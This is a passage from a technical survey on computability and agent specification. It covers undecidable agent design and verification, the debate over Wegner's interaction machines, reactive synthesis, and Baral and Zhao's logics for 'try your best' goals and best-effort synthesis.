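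For maintenance tasks with no time limit, a machine can confirm every "no" by finding a length of time for which no agent can avoid the bad states. If a machine could also confirm every "yes", running the two searches side by side would decide the problem, but the problem is undecidable. It is therefore not recursively enumerable.

There are even maintenance tasks that some agent can carry out forever but no program can. In one such task, all programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the agent writes one bit at each step. The environment runs the programs a little further each time, and enters a bad state if it finds that program n, given the input n, returned the same bit that the agent wrote at step n. The agent stays safe if it writes the opposite bit whenever program n returns one, so a successful sequence of bits exists. But suppose that some program, say program 57, computed the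 agent's bits. Given the input 57, it would return the bit that the agent wrote at step 57, and the environment would eventually find the match.

Laurence and colleagues define an agent as a function, so the answer for this task is "yes" even though nobody could build the agent. The answer would be "no" only if the definition also required an agent to be a program, which is the first premise of the argument for ordinary computation. The example is a standard construction from computability theory for showing that some infinite sequences are not computable, and it is not evidence that real agents can produce them.

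### Conditions that no notation can name

No notation can state every condition on infinite runs, so a new language for agents would also leave some out. A formula is a finite string of symbols, so we can number all the formulas of a notation, with shorter ones first. For each number n, let run n be the endless run in which the robot is in the office at step n and in the corridor at every other step. Consider the condition that each run n satisfies exactly when formula n is false of it. Formula 1 does not state this condition, because the two disagree about run 1. Formula 2 disagrees with it about run 2, and so on through the list. Adding a symbol for the missing condition does not help, because the formulas of the enlarged notation can also be numbered, and the same argument then produces another missing condition.

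The same argument applies to decision problems, since each is a set of strings. We can number all the finite strings and all the descriptions of such sets that a notation allows. The notation then cannot describe the set that contains string n exactly when description n excludes it. Classical computer science therefore has just as many problems that a given notation cannot describe, so the argument does not support either side.

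It also has little bearing on tasks that people care about, because the missing condition is artificial and no designer would ask for it. To show that a notation is inadequate for agents, one must find a goal that people understand and want, and prove that no formula can express it, as Baral and Zhao did for "try your best". The gap disappears if runs have a fixed length, because there are then only finitely many runs and a specification can list the acceptable ones, although the list may be far too long to write out.

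### Checking a finished agent

Agent verification is the problem of deciding whether an existing agent succeeds at a given task on every run in a given environment. When runs are capped, this is usually easier than designing an agent. If an environment has only one action, only one agent is possible, so Stewart's one-action results are in effect about verification. With one action and three or more states, the problem is co-NP-complete, and a single failing run proves that the answer is "no". The general case reduces to the one-action case if the agent's program runs in polynomial time, because the program can then be built into the environment's rule.

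Without a cap on how long the agent runs, verification is undecidable. For any program, we can build a robot controller that simulates one step of the program at each moment while the robot waits, then drives the robot down the stairs if the program stops. The robot stays off the stairs forever exactly when the program never stops, so a method that could check whether any controller keeps the robot off the stairs would solve the halting problem.

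Rice's theorem extends this kind of result to almost any question about what programs compute. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, states it for partial computable functions, which are the functions computed by programs that may run forever on some inputs. If some of these functions have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its function has the property. The theorem covers only properties of behaviour, so it does not rule out checking properties of a program's text. For example, a program can count the states in a machine's description to check whether there are at most 100.

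The proof resembles the stairs example. Suppose we want to know which programs have some property. Assume that program g has it and that a program that never answers does not. For any program M, we can write a new program that first runs M and then, if M stops, does whatever g does. The new program has the property exactly when M stops. If a program that never answers does have the property, the same argument works with the property's opposite.

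Several papers from 2026 apply results of this kind to advanced AI. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that proposes changes to itself and an automatic gate that accepts or rejects them. They prove that no gate that always gives an answer can accept every improvement and reject every other change. In the proof, an agent scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. The current agent scores 0. The proposed replacement runs the gate on itself and outputs 0 if the gate accepts it or 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate either accepts a change that is not an improvement or rejects one that is.

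Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result nearly restates Rice's theorem, though their proof constructs the troublesome replacement explicitly. They also show that the problem remains if the gate only has to find one improvement among the proposals, or if it may use randomness and err up to a third of the time. The problem disappears if the gate only has to judge a finite number of proposals by what they do within a fixed time. The guarantee then covers only this limited score, and they construct a series of updates in which the limited score rises at every step while the true score falls.

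Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no computable procedure can certify general intelligence, which the paper defines relative to a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as time and memory. General intelligence in this sense is a property of behaviour that some agents have and others lack, so the paper concludes from Rice's theorem that it is undecidable. This step is doubtful because Rice's theorem is about all programs, and its proof needs programs that may run another program for as long as it takes. Majumdar's agents must stay within the budget, and a time limit would exclude such programs. If there were also only finitely many tasks, with known probabilities, a tester could in principle work out how the agent does on each one. Undecidability might still hold for infinite families of tasks, but it would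 need a different proof.

Gumbau Mezquita considers the objection that real machines are finite. According to Gumbau Mezquita, Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that restricting AI to finite systems that always halt makes its alignment decidable. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for any one fixed system, but notes that the check can be intractable and replies that a system that rewrites itself needs a guarantee across all the finite configurations it might adopt. Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can list all the statements of first-order logic that hold in every finite structure. The reply is somewhat persuasive for a system that can keep acquiring memory. On a computer with fixed memory, however, every rewritten version of the program is just another state of the same finite machine, so a complete check of that machine would cover it.

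Rice's theorem applies to programs in general, not just agents. Whether a program sorts every list correctly is undecidable for the same reason, yet programmers prove that particular sorting programs are correct. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, and programmers avoid this limit by choosing which programs to consider. Stewart does something similar when he defines an environment. No program can decide in general whether a rule τ runs in polynomial time, so he attaches a number k to each rule and stops it after n^k + k steps on an input of length n.

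The sorting example also shows that a requirement can be undecidable and still easy to specify. Proving a property undecidable requires stating it exactly, since otherwise there would be no definite set of programs to decide about. These theorems therefore cannot support the claim that existing notations cannot specify agents' tasks.

### What has to be written beforehand

Wooldridge's method starts from a written description of the environment and the condition for success, and its answer is reliable only if both are described accurately. The three versions of the office door gave "yes", "no" and "yes", and the designer could not work out which one describes the real door by computing on the texts alone.

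The condition for success raises the same difficulty. In the parcel robot's environment, the states recorded only where the robot was, and the goal was for it to be in the office. A robot that left the parcel in the mail room would pass. To rule this out, the states must also record whether the parcel is in the mail room, the corridor, the office or on the robot, which makes 12 states instead of three. The marking procedure works equally well on either version, and running it doesn't reveal that the shorter one leaves out the parcel.

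## Do tasks that never end need more than ordinary computation?

A program that solves the agent design problem reads a finished text and nothing else. Agents seldom work this way. The controller of a self-driving car receives new camera images for as long as the car is moving, and an airline's booking system may run for years without producing a final answer. Wegner (1996), in *The Paradigm Shift from Algorithms to Interaction*, concluded that such systems can do things no algorithm can. The paper, the final draft of an article published in 1997, started a dispute that lasted well over a decade.

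### Wegner's argument

Wegner uses "algorithm" to mean a procedure that receives its whole input at the start and whose output depends on nothing else. His example of a task beyond algorithms is driving home from work, because a procedure that takes no input along the way cannot respond to traffic. He compares an algorithm to a sales contract, which exchanges one output for one input, and an interactive system to a marriage contract, which covers whatever may happen over the years. A bank account is interactive because the answer to "check balance" depends not only on the request but also on deposits and withdrawals that the program neither predicts nor controls.

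Wegner describes a Turing machine as starting with a finite input on its tape and accepting nothing from outside while it computes. He adds input and output actions, calls the result an interaction machine, and claims that its behaviour cannot be reduced to a Turing machine's. His formal argument is that however long a tape we write to represent the input, someone outside can always add another symbol. The possible inputs are therefore infinite streams, which, unlike finite strings, cannot be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. He infers that no specification can cover everything an interactive system does, and that it is generally impossible to prove that such a system never misbehaves. He concludes that designers should instead describe a system piecemeal, through its interfaces, such as those a booking system has for travel agents, passengers and accountants.

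Wegner argues that even a machine that only repeats its input has richer behaviour than a Turing machine. Suppose it plays chess against two masters at once, as White against one and Black against the other, and copies each master's moves onto the other's board. Unless the games are drawn, it wins one of them without knowing any chess.

### What an interactive machine can compute

The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute every function that a person could compute by following fixed rules. Wegner accepted the thesis for algorithms but called it invalid when computing includes interaction. In *Why Church's thesis still holds*, Prasse and Rittgen (1998) replied that Wegner's definition of computability differs markedly from the classical one and that the thesis survives his criticism. Ammon (2009), who sides with Wegner, quotes Prasse and Rittgen's conclusion in *Beyond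 Turing Machines* that interaction machines "cannot compute non-recursive functions", meaning functions that no Turing machine can compute.

The bank account program, for example, may answer "check balance" with 50 on Monday and 80 on Tuesday, because its answer is a function of all the messages so far, not just the latest one. It adds the deposits and subtracts the withdrawals. Even if the stream of messages never ends, the program only ever has to respond to those it has already received. There are finitely many of these, so they form a finite string, and a Turing machine can compute the same balance from that string.

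Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation*, consider the difference between live input and a tape trivial. If every keystroke a computer received during its working life were recorded and fed to an identical computer started with the same program, the second computer would pass through the same states and produce the same outputs. They also note that the machine in Turing's 1950 test holds a typed conversation with a person, and that Turing saw no need for a new kind of computer to do it.

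They also say that, to change their minds, someone would have to exhibit a problem that no Turing machine decides and a new kind of machine that decides it and could physically be built. The copying chess player doesn't meet this standard. If someone types in correct answers to the halting problem, it will print them, but it is only relaying them, as a telegraph line would.

Aaronson's 2012 blog post *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine* replied with a parody, in which someone demands a new model of computation with toasting as a basic operation because a Turing machine cannot toast bread. But nobody ever claimed that a Turing machine could toast bread without being connected to a toaster, and a connected machine can easily handle the toaster's internal logic. Aaronson thinks the same holds for interaction, and he points out that computer scientists who accept Turing's model have spent decades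 studying interactive proofs and communication protocols.

### How Wegner's side answered

Dina Goldin, who worked with Wegner, defined the interaction machine exactly, as a persistent Turing machine. *Turing machines, transition systems, and interaction* describes it as carrying out an endless sequence of normal Turing machine computations, each of which starts when the machine reads an input and ends when it produces an output. A work tape keeps its contents between computations, so the machine can keep an account balance from one message to the next. In *Persistent Turing Machines as a Model of Interactive Computation*, Goldin (2000) calls this a minimal extension of Turing machines and suggests it as a model for databases and intelligent agents.

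Cockshott and Michaelson show that a small change turns an ordinary Turing machine into a persistent one. They start with a machine that has separate tapes for input, output and working, and replace every instruction to halt with an instruction to return to the starting state. The working tape keeps its contents, and the machine reads its next input. They conclude that a persistent Turing machine is an ordinary one that never stops. Goldin can still call it more expressive, because she compares machines by their streams of inputs and outputs, and an ordinary machine that halts after one answer has no such stream. Her comparison does not concern which functions a machine can compute.

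Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin, in *Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and Turing Machines*, made the stronger claim that interaction machines can accept any set of strings. Their proof uses a possibly infinite chain of very simple machines, one for each string in the set. Each machine accepts its own string and passes any other string to the next machine. No Turing machine accepts exactly the set of programs that run forever. A chain for this set has one machine for each such program, so every program in the set eventually reaches the machine that accepts it.

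The proof is valid, but the choice of machines already contains the answers. If a program could work out which machine comes next, an ordinary Turing machine could build the chain as it went along and accept the same strings. So no program can work out the sequence of machines in a chain that accepts exactly the programs that run forever. The choice of machines therefore supplies uncomputable information, although Wegner and colleagues say that their machines use none, unlike some machines with an oracle. The theorem also has little to do with driving home, because the chain receives one finite string at the start and no further input.

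Ammon relies on the fact that no Turing machine can list all the computable functions that give an answer for every number. Given any list of such functions that a machine produces, one can construct another that is missing from it, as with the conditions that no notation can name. Ammon argues that a system that keeps constructing such functions by interacting with its environment goes beyond any machine fixed in advance. But each new function is computable, and Ammon acknowledges that a Turing machine can carry out the construction. Ammon also says that the work should not be read as refuting the Church–Turing thesis.

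In *Beyond the Turing Limit*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2001) define an interactive Turing machine that reads one symbol and writes one symbol at every step, forever. They find that this machine cannot compute anything uncomputable. It does gain power when they add "advice", a function that gives the machine extra information depending only on how much time has passed, and that need not be computable.

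One of their examples is a machine that receives descriptions of Turing machines, in order of length, and must decide whether each would accept its own description. No interactive Turing machine can do this without advice. The advice for length n is the description of the machine of that length that runs longest before halting on its own description. The advised machine runs this longest-running machine and the machine in question side by side, one step at a time. If the longest-running machine stops first, the other will never stop, so the answer is "no".

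Wiedermann and van Leeuwen use advice to model the Internet, whose hardware and software people keep changing in ways that nobody programmed in advance. They conclude that such systems are "in theory" more powerful than classical ones. But people will have made only finitely many changes by any given date, and one ordinary program could contain them all. Such a system would exceed the power of Turing machines only if the endless series of future changes encoded something uncomputable, and there is no reason to think that engineers' upgrades do.

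### Whether one input and one output describe the task

None of these replies shows that "receive one input, return one output" describes well what an interactive system has to do. Some of Wegner's critics conceded this. The University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on Wegner Paper*, written for students who had reviewed the paper, calls all his arguments faulty but finds a good idea in them. In the comments on Aaronson's post, Vijay D'Silva wrote that Turing machines can simulate every interactive formalism but are usually inconvenient for studying interaction, because the details of the encoding obscure the interesting questions. Aaronson agreed that Turing machines do not satisfactorily capture some fundamental aspects of computation.

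Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind*, defend only this weaker claim. They list seven ways in which a system can differ from a Turing machine that takes a fixed input, including interaction, concurrency and processes that run forever. They say these differences change which processes and relations a formalism can represent, but not which functions are computable. For example, a fixed list of inputs leaves out how an agent's actions influence what it observes next.

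Cockshott and Michaelson's recording reproduces only what one controller did on one drive. If a different controller is given the same camera images and brakes earlier, the images after that moment no longer show what the car would see. To find out whether the second controller drives well, we need a rule for how the traffic responds, which Laurence and colleagues' model of an environment provides. So a recording of inputs is not enough to state the task, even when two machines have equal computing power.

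Tasks that never end also change what counts as a correct answer. We can check a primality test one input at a time, because its answer for 91 is right or wrong regardless of its answer for 97. Suppose instead that a robot must eventually reach its charger and can leave for it at any time. Waiting one more step never makes success impossible, so no single action is a mistake, but a robot that waits at every step fails.

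A complete list of a system's possible runs may still omit which choices are open to its user. Suppose two drinks machines each take a coin and then serve tea or coffee. One lets the customer choose. In the other, only one of the two buttons works, selected at random when the coin drops. Both machines have the same two possible runs, "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee", but a customer who wants tea can rely only on the first machine. Martin, Magnaudet and Conversy (2022), in *Modelling interactive computing systems*, credit the computer scientist Robin Milner with showing that interactive systems must be compared by more than the sequences they allow. His test, bisimilarity, also compares which choices remain open at each point.

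Interaction also gives a machine information it could not have produced alone. Cockshott and Michaelson consider a computer with an empty disk and a start-up chip that holds 2¹⁹ bits, or 64 kilobytes. Without input, the information on its disk and in its output cannot exceed about 2¹⁹ bits, however long it runs, because the chip's program determines all of it. A computer that reads from a keyboard or a network has no such limit. Cockshott and Michaelson accept that Wegner's distinction has some practical validity in this sense.

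### Reactive synthesis

Ordinary computer science has a standard way to state endless interactive tasks as decision problems. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked for a method that takes a requirement on endless streams of inputs and outputs and either produces a circuit that meets it or shows that none exists. Büchi and Landweber found one in 1969 for a logic that can express everything linear temporal logic (LTL) can. Pnueli and Rosner studied the problem, now called reactive synthesis, for LTL itself in 1989.

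In the LTL version, as De Giacomo, Maubert and Murano describe it in *Nondeterministic Strategies and their Refinement in Strategy Logic*, the environment chooses the inputs in each round, and then the system chooses the outputs. The system's strategy is a function from the inputs so far to the next output. A formula is realizable if some strategy makes it true for every endless stream of inputs. Whether a formula is realizable is a yes-or-no question about a finite string, so it is an ordinary decision problem, even though the system the formula describes never stops.

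Suppose that each input and output is a single bit, and consider the formula "always, the output now equals the next input". Some runs satisfy it, such as one in which every bit is 0. But no system can guarantee it. Whatever the system outputs in the first round, the environment can choose the opposite bit as the second input. Similar requirements are easy to meet:

| Requirement | Does some run satisfy it? | Can a system guarantee it? |
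|---|---|---|
| The output always equals the current input | Yes | Yes, by copying |
| The output always equals the previous input (from round 2) | Yes | Yes, with one bit of memory |
| The output always equals the next input | Yes | No |

The last requirement becomes trivial if the system receives the whole stream in advance, because it can copy the stream and leave out the first bit. Every input stream has a correct output stream, but no strategy produces the correct output in time for every input stream. The task is impossible because the output is due before the information arrives, and a function from complete inputs to complete outputs leaves out this timing. Wegner was right that the timing matters, and the definition of realizability accounts for it without a new kind of machine.

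Deciding whether an LTL formula is realizable is 2EXPTIME-complete, as De Giacomo and colleagues report from Pnueli and Rosner's work. Problems in 2EXPTIME can be solved in at most about 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, where n is a polynomial in the length of the input. That is about 4 billion steps for n = 5 and 18 quintillion for n = 6. Deciding whether at least one run satisfies an LTL formula is only PSPACE-complete, as Sistla and Clarke proved in 1985. Both results describe the worst case, as the agent design results do.

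The problem is at least decidable, unlike agent design without a time limit. Büchi and Landweber's result implies that if any strategy, computable or not, meets an LTL requirement, then a program with a fixed, finite amount of memory also meets it. An endless task stated in LTL therefore never needs more than ordinary computation, or even a full Turing machine, whose memory can grow without limit.

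Reactive synthesis also counters Wegner's argument that nobody can specify an interactive system completely. He is right that no numbered list can include every infinite input stream, but a specification doesn't need such a list. "The output always equals the previous input" can be written as one short formula that covers every stream. It is also easy to prove that a program always meets this requirement if it stores each bit and outputs it in the next round.

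### Computability logic

Reactive synthesis asks a yes-or-no question about an interactive task. The logician Giorgi Japaridze instead changed the definition of a problem. In computability logic, which he introduced in 2003, a problem is a game between a machine and its environment. To solve the problem is to have an algorithm that wins the game however the environment plays. Formulas stand for games, and two of the logic's operators show who makes a choice:

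- In ⊓x A(x), the environment chooses a value for x, and the game continues as A for that value.
- In A ⊔ B, the machine chooses one of the games A and B, and play continues with that one.

A plain statement such as "91 is prime" is a game with no moves, which the machine wins if the statement is true. The classical decision problem for a property p is then a game with two moves:

⊓x ( p(x) ⊔ ¬p(x) )

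If p means "is prime", the environment might begin by choosing 91. The machine then chooses "91 is prime" or "91 is not prime". It wins by choosing the second, because 91 is 7 times 13. An algorithm can always win this game exactly when it can decide which numbers are prime. If the formula used the ordinary "or", ∨, instead of ⊔, the machine would win without doing anything, since every number is either prime or not. A search problem also has two moves, but the machine names an object instead of choosing between "yes" and "no".

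Longer formulas describe longer exchanges, and some games go on forever. This gives an exact meaning to Wegner's view that a task with one input and one output is a special case. But interaction doesn't increase the machine's computing power, because Japaridze's machines are Turing machines that can also make moves and read the environment's moves. For example, if p(x) means "program x eventually stops", then for every x one of the machine's two moves is correct, but no machine can choose the correct move for every x.

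Japaridze also uses the chess trick as an example. In his notation, ¬ swaps the two players' roles, so "Chess ∨ ¬Chess" is a pair of games in which the machine plays White on one board and Black on the other and has to win at least one. If there are no draws, the machine can win by copying moves between the boards. In "Chess ⊔ ¬Chess", the machine has to pick one board and play only there, so it has no moves to copy and has to play chess well enough to win. The trick works because of how the task is set up, and a very simple program can carry it out.

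Computability logic is less suited to driving because Japaridze restricts it to games in which delaying a move never makes a player lose. This restriction is reasonable for chess without a clock or for database queries, but a car that brakes a second late may crash.

### Specifying the drive home

Reactive synthesis can represent timing by making each round last, say, a tenth of a second. The inputs would be facts about the road, and the outputs would be commands to the car. A first attempt at a requirement might be "never collide, and eventually reach home". If the formula places no limits on the traffic, no controller can guarantee this, since another driver might ram the car or the road might stay blocked forever.

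The usual remedy is to write assumptions about the environment into the formula. For instance, the formula might require the car to get home eventually if the road ahead is clear again and again. This version may be realizable, but a controller can also satisfy it by making the assumption false. If the car parks across both lanes and causes a permanent jam, the road is never clear again and the formula holds. The designer therefore has to decide what other drivers might do and which of the car's effects on them are acceptable. Even then, there may be no realistic assumption strong enough to guarantee arrival. Best-effort synthesis does not require a guarantee and instead looks for a policy that no other policy improves on.

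## Can "try your best" be written in a standard logic?

When nothing a robot does can guarantee success, we may still want it to do what it can. Baral and Zhao studied one precise version of this goal, in which the robot must guarantee p if possible and otherwise always keep p reachable. They proved that LTL and CTL* cannot express this goal, and neither can π-CTL*, a stronger logic they had designed for such goals two years earlier.

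### Paths and policies

The path quantifiers of CTL*, A and E, don't depend on a robot's policy. Suppose a robot in the corridor can either wait or push the office door, which may stick, and p means "the robot is in the office". Then "E eventually p" is true even if the robot's policy is to wait forever, and "A eventually p" is false even if its policy is perfect, because waiting forever is a possible path.

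In *Goal specification in presence of non-deterministic actions* (2004), Baral and Zhao therefore added two quantifiers that depend on the robot's policy. Aπ means "on every path the policy allows", and Eπ means "on some path the policy allows". They kept A and E because some goals need both kinds of quantifier. For example, "E eventually p → Eπ eventually p" requires the policy to allow some path to the office if one exists.

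In π-CTL* one can state three standards of success that planning researchers commonly use:

| Kind of policy | Formula | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Eπ eventually p | The robot may reach the office. |
| Strong | Aπ eventually p | The robot is certain to reach the office. |
| Strong-cyclic | Aπ always Eπ eventually p | Whatever has happened so far, the robot may still reach the office. |

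Pushing until the door opens is a strong-cyclic policy. It isn't strong, because the door might stick every time.

Zhao (2010), in *Representing and Reasoning about Goals and Policies of Agents*, proves that CTL* alone cannot express "try your best" goals. His proof compares two environments. In the first, the agent can choose between two destinations. In the second, it has a single action that may lead to either one. Both environments have the same paths, so every CTL* formula that is true in one is true in the other. This means no CTL* formula can require a particular destination when the agent has a choice and allow either when it does not. The drinks machines that Milner's test distinguishes differ in the same way.

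### The proof for π-CTL*

Suppose there are two buildings. In the plain building, the robot can only push or wait. In the badge building, it can also use a badge, which always opens the door. Once the robot is in the office, it stays there.

The policy "always push" meets Baral and Zhao's goal in the plain building, because no policy can guarantee reaching the office and pushing keeps it reachable. The same policy fails in the badge building, because the robot could have guaranteed reaching the office by using the badge.

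Baral and Zhao show that, for this policy, every π-CTL* formula has the same truth value in both buildings. The badge only lets the robot move from the corridor to the office, and a push can already do that, so the badge adds no new sequence of states. The policy never uses the badge, so the paths it allows are also the same. The proof then builds up from short formulas to long ones:

- A formula with no operators, such as p, depends only on the current state.
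- "Not", "and" and "or" combine shorter formulas whose truth values already agree.
- "Next", "always", "eventually" and "until" apply shorter formulas to later states on a single path, and the buildings share all their paths.
- A and E range over all paths, which are the same in both buildings. Aπ and Eπ range over the policy's paths, which are also the same.

A formula for the goal would have to be true of "always push" in the plain building and false of it in the badge building, so no such formula exists. The result covers CTL* because π-CTL* contains it. It also covers LTL, since requiring an LTL formula to hold on all of the robot's runs amounts to putting Aπ in front of the formula.

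The 2006 proof relies on readers agreeing about which policies satisfy the goal stated in English. Zhao's thesis removes this weakness by defining goals mathematically. For each environment and starting state, a goal specifies which sets of runs are acceptable, and a policy is acceptable if the set of all runs it allows is one of these.

The proof also depends on formulas describing only states. Suppose we add the robot's last action to the state. The following CTL* formula is then true in the corridor of the badge building and false in the plain one:

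(E next "the robot just used the badge") and (A next (if "the robot just used the badge", then p))

Nesting this pattern handles guarantees that take several steps, but the formula grows with the number of steps. So the theorem establishes a gap in logics that leave out actions, and changing the description of the environment can partly fill it.

### Quantifying over policies

Baral and Zhao filled the gap by extending the logic. P-CTL* adds the quantifiers EP, "there exists a policy", and AP, "for all policies". EP f is true in a state if some policy makes f true from there, and any Aπ or Eπ inside f then refers to that policy. Their goal becomes:

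Aπ always [ (EP Aπ eventually p → Aπ eventually p) and (not EP Aπ eventually p → Aπ always Eπ eventually p) ]

In the corridor of the badge building, "EP Aπ eventually p" is true because the policy that uses the badge satisfies "Aπ eventually p". The robot's own policy must then satisfy "Aπ eventually p" too, and "always push" does not. In the corridor of the plain building, no policy satisfies "Aπ eventually p", so the second half of the formula applies, and "always push" satisfies it.

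A complete goal should not begin with the quantifier EP. EP replaces the policy we are judging with another one, so the formula would be true of every policy or of none.

P-CTL* can also express goals other than trying one's best. Suppose a robot has to reach a destination without ever losing the ability to recharge. Baral and Zhao write this as "Aπ ((EP Aπ eventually at the charger) until at the destination)". On the way, the robot must always have a policy that guarantees reaching a charger, even if it never uses that policy. "E eventually at the charger" would be too weak, because it is true even if the robot could reach a charger only by luck.

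### Five policies for one robot

Baral and Zhao's main example has five states and six actions, which we can turn into a story about a robot. From the start, "set out" takes the robot to the front door, the side door or a pit that it cannot leave, and "jump" takes it straight into the pit. At the front door, "badge" always gets it into the office, and "push" either gets it in or leaves it where it is. The side door has no badge reader, but "push" works the same way there, and "ram" takes the robot either into the office or into the pit.

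No policy is strong or even strong-cyclic from the start, because setting out may lead to the pit. Every policy that sets out, even a careless one, satisfies the plain weak goal. Baral and Zhao therefore use three conditional goals, one each for weak, strong and strong-cyclic policies. Each goal requires that, in every state the robot reaches, if some policy from there is of the given kind, the robot's own policy is too. The goal for strong policies is "Aπ always (EP Aπ eventually p → Aπ eventually p)".

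| Policy | At the start | At the front door | At the side door | Weak condition | Strong condition | Strong-cyclic condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set out | Badge | Push | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Set out | Badge | Ram | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Set out | Push | Push | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Set out | Push | Ram | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | Jump | – | – | No | Yes | Yes |

Policies 3 and 4 fail the strong condition because they push at the front door, where using the badge would guarantee success. Policies 2 and 4 fail the strong-cyclic condition because they risk the pit at the side door, where pushing would keep the office reachable. Policy 5 passes both conditions only because it never gets to a place from which a strong or strong-cyclic policy exists. It fails the weak condition because setting out would have created a chance of success.

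Only policy 1 passes all three. Baral and Zhao offer the combination as a way to formalize "try your best to reach p". If the office is unreachable from the start, every policy passes, so even a robot that gives up counts as having tried its best.

They also wrote in 2006 that no π-CTL* formula accepts policy 1 alone. That isn't right for this environment, because formulas in their example can refer to individual places. We can therefore require "Aπ eventually p" whenever the robot is at the front door, "Aπ always Eπ eventually p" whenever it is at the side door, and "Eπ eventually p" at the start. Zhao is more careful in the thesis, allowing that π-CTL* formulas might separate some of these policies. But no single π-CTL* formula works in every environment. A designer who knows the building can work out what is achievable and write that down, so the theorem matters most when someone has to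 state the goal before seeing the map.

### Strategies in ordinary verification

Baral and Zhao conclude that specifying a goal for an agent differs from specifying a program, and remark that nobody requires a program to "try its best to sort". But a sorting program can always succeed, while programs that depend on something outside their control often can't, and verification researchers have also asked how those programs should behave. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes work by Faella on systems that cannot enforce their requirement. On this approach, a good system still tries to meet the requirement, and Faella suggested choosing a system that no other dominates.

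Some logics in ordinary verification also quantify over policies, which are usually called strategies in that field. Baral and Zhao acknowledge that alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), published by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman in 2002, quantified over them before P-CTL* did. ATL describes games between several players. If we treat the door as a player that decides when to stick, the ATL formula "the robot has a strategy that ensures eventually p" is true in the badge building and false in the plain one. This formula corresponds to "EP Aπ eventually p", the part of the goal that π-CTL* could not express.

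Baral and Zhao give two reasons why the match is inexact. In ATL, the players' moves together determine the next state, so a non-deterministic action has to be rewritten as a move by a second player, which is a matter of encoding. They also say that "E eventually p" has no counterpart in such games. This seems mistaken, because the robot and the door can together produce any path in the building, and ATL can express that the players, acting together, have a way to reach p.

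A more serious difference is that ATL formulas express whether a suitable strategy exists, without referring to the particular policy we want to judge. Strategy logic, also from verification, has variables for strategies. We can let x stand for the robot's policy and write a formula for this condition: at every point on every run of x, if some strategy y would reach p whatever the door does, then so does x, and otherwise p stays reachable under x. This is Baral and Zhao's goal in almost the same form.

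The remaining difference is that strategies in strategy logic may depend on the whole history, while policies in P-CTL* depend only on the current state. This doesn't matter when the goal is to reach a single place, but it can matter for "visit p, then q", as it did for the robot that shuttles along the corridor. Zhao defines a version of P-CTL* with history-dependent policies for such goals, and also concedes that ATL and its relatives may be able to represent P-CTL* goals.

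Security researchers use another ordinary tool, the hyperproperty, which is a condition on a whole set of runs. A standard example is that changing a program's secret inputs must never change its public outputs. Detecting a violation requires comparing two runs. "Strong-cyclic" is also a condition on the set of runs that a policy allows, because it requires every unfinished run to have a continuation that reaches p.

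A single hyperproperty of the policy's runs still cannot express Baral and Zhao's goal, because "always push" produces the same set of runs in both buildings but is acceptable in only one. Zhao's definition of a goal handles this by allowing a different hyperproperty for each environment.

Baral and Zhao's theorem shows that some goals require comparing the agent's policy with ones it did not follow, which LTL and CTL* cannot do. This doesn't show that AI needs its own language, because verification researchers had already built a logic that quantifies over strategies, for systems whose components act against or alongside one another.

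### Keeping LTL and changing what counts as a solution

We can also put the comparison between policies in the definition of a solution instead of in the formula. Best-effort synthesis does this, so the goal stays a plain LTL formula such as "eventually p". Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin study this approach in *Best-Effort Synthesis* (2021) for environments that are also described in LTL.

The definition uses environment strategies. An environment strategy for the door is a complete rule for how the door will respond to anything the robot might do. One policy dominates another if it achieves the goal against every environment strategy where the other policy does. It strictly dominates the other if it also achieves the goal against at least one where the other fails. A policy is best-effort if no policy strictly dominates it.

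In the badge building, using the badge succeeds against every door, so it strictly dominates "always push", which fails if the door sticks forever. In the plain building, "push three times, then give up" is not best-effort, because "always push" succeeds in all the same cases and also when the door opens on the fourth attempt.

There is an equivalent definition that looks at one history at a time. As *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) explains, a best-effort policy does the following after every history it can produce:

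- If some policy can guarantee the goal from there, it guarantees the goal.
- If no policy can, but the goal is still possible, it achieves the goal provided the environment cooperates.
- If the goal has become impossible, it may take any permitted action.

A best-effort policy always exists, but a policy that guarantees success may not. If some policy does guarantee success, the best-effort policies are exactly those that guarantee it.

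A "dominant" policy, which dominates every other policy, may not exist. If the side door always sticks but gives way when rammed, pushing fails and ramming succeeds. If the door opens when pushed and ramming sends the robot into the pit, the results are reversed. Neither policy dominates the other. According to *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024), when a dominant policy exists, every best-effort policy is dominant.

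Of the five policies for the robot, this definition accepts 1 and 2. It rejects 3 and 4 for ignoring the badge and 5 for jumping. It accepts ramming because the description doesn't guarantee that the side door will ever open when pushed. Baral and Zhao's combined formula is stricter here because it ranks a policy that keeps the office reachable above one that may end in the pit.

Best-effort synthesis doesn't rule out long delays, such as the parcel that arrives a year late. A robot that waits a year before its first push is still best-effort, because under some environment strategy the door opens only if the robot has waited that long.

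Aminof and colleagues prove that best-effort synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same complexity as ordinary synthesis from LTL. It also seems to require little extra computation in practice. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) uses LTLf, a version of LTL for finite runs, and reports only a small overhead compared with computing strong policies.

"Good-enough" synthesis moves the comparison back into a formula. For a requirement φ on endless streams of inputs and outputs, *Synthesizing Good-Enough Strategies for LTLf Specifications* (2021) reduces the problem to ordinary synthesis for the formula:

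(some choice of outputs satisfies φ) → φ

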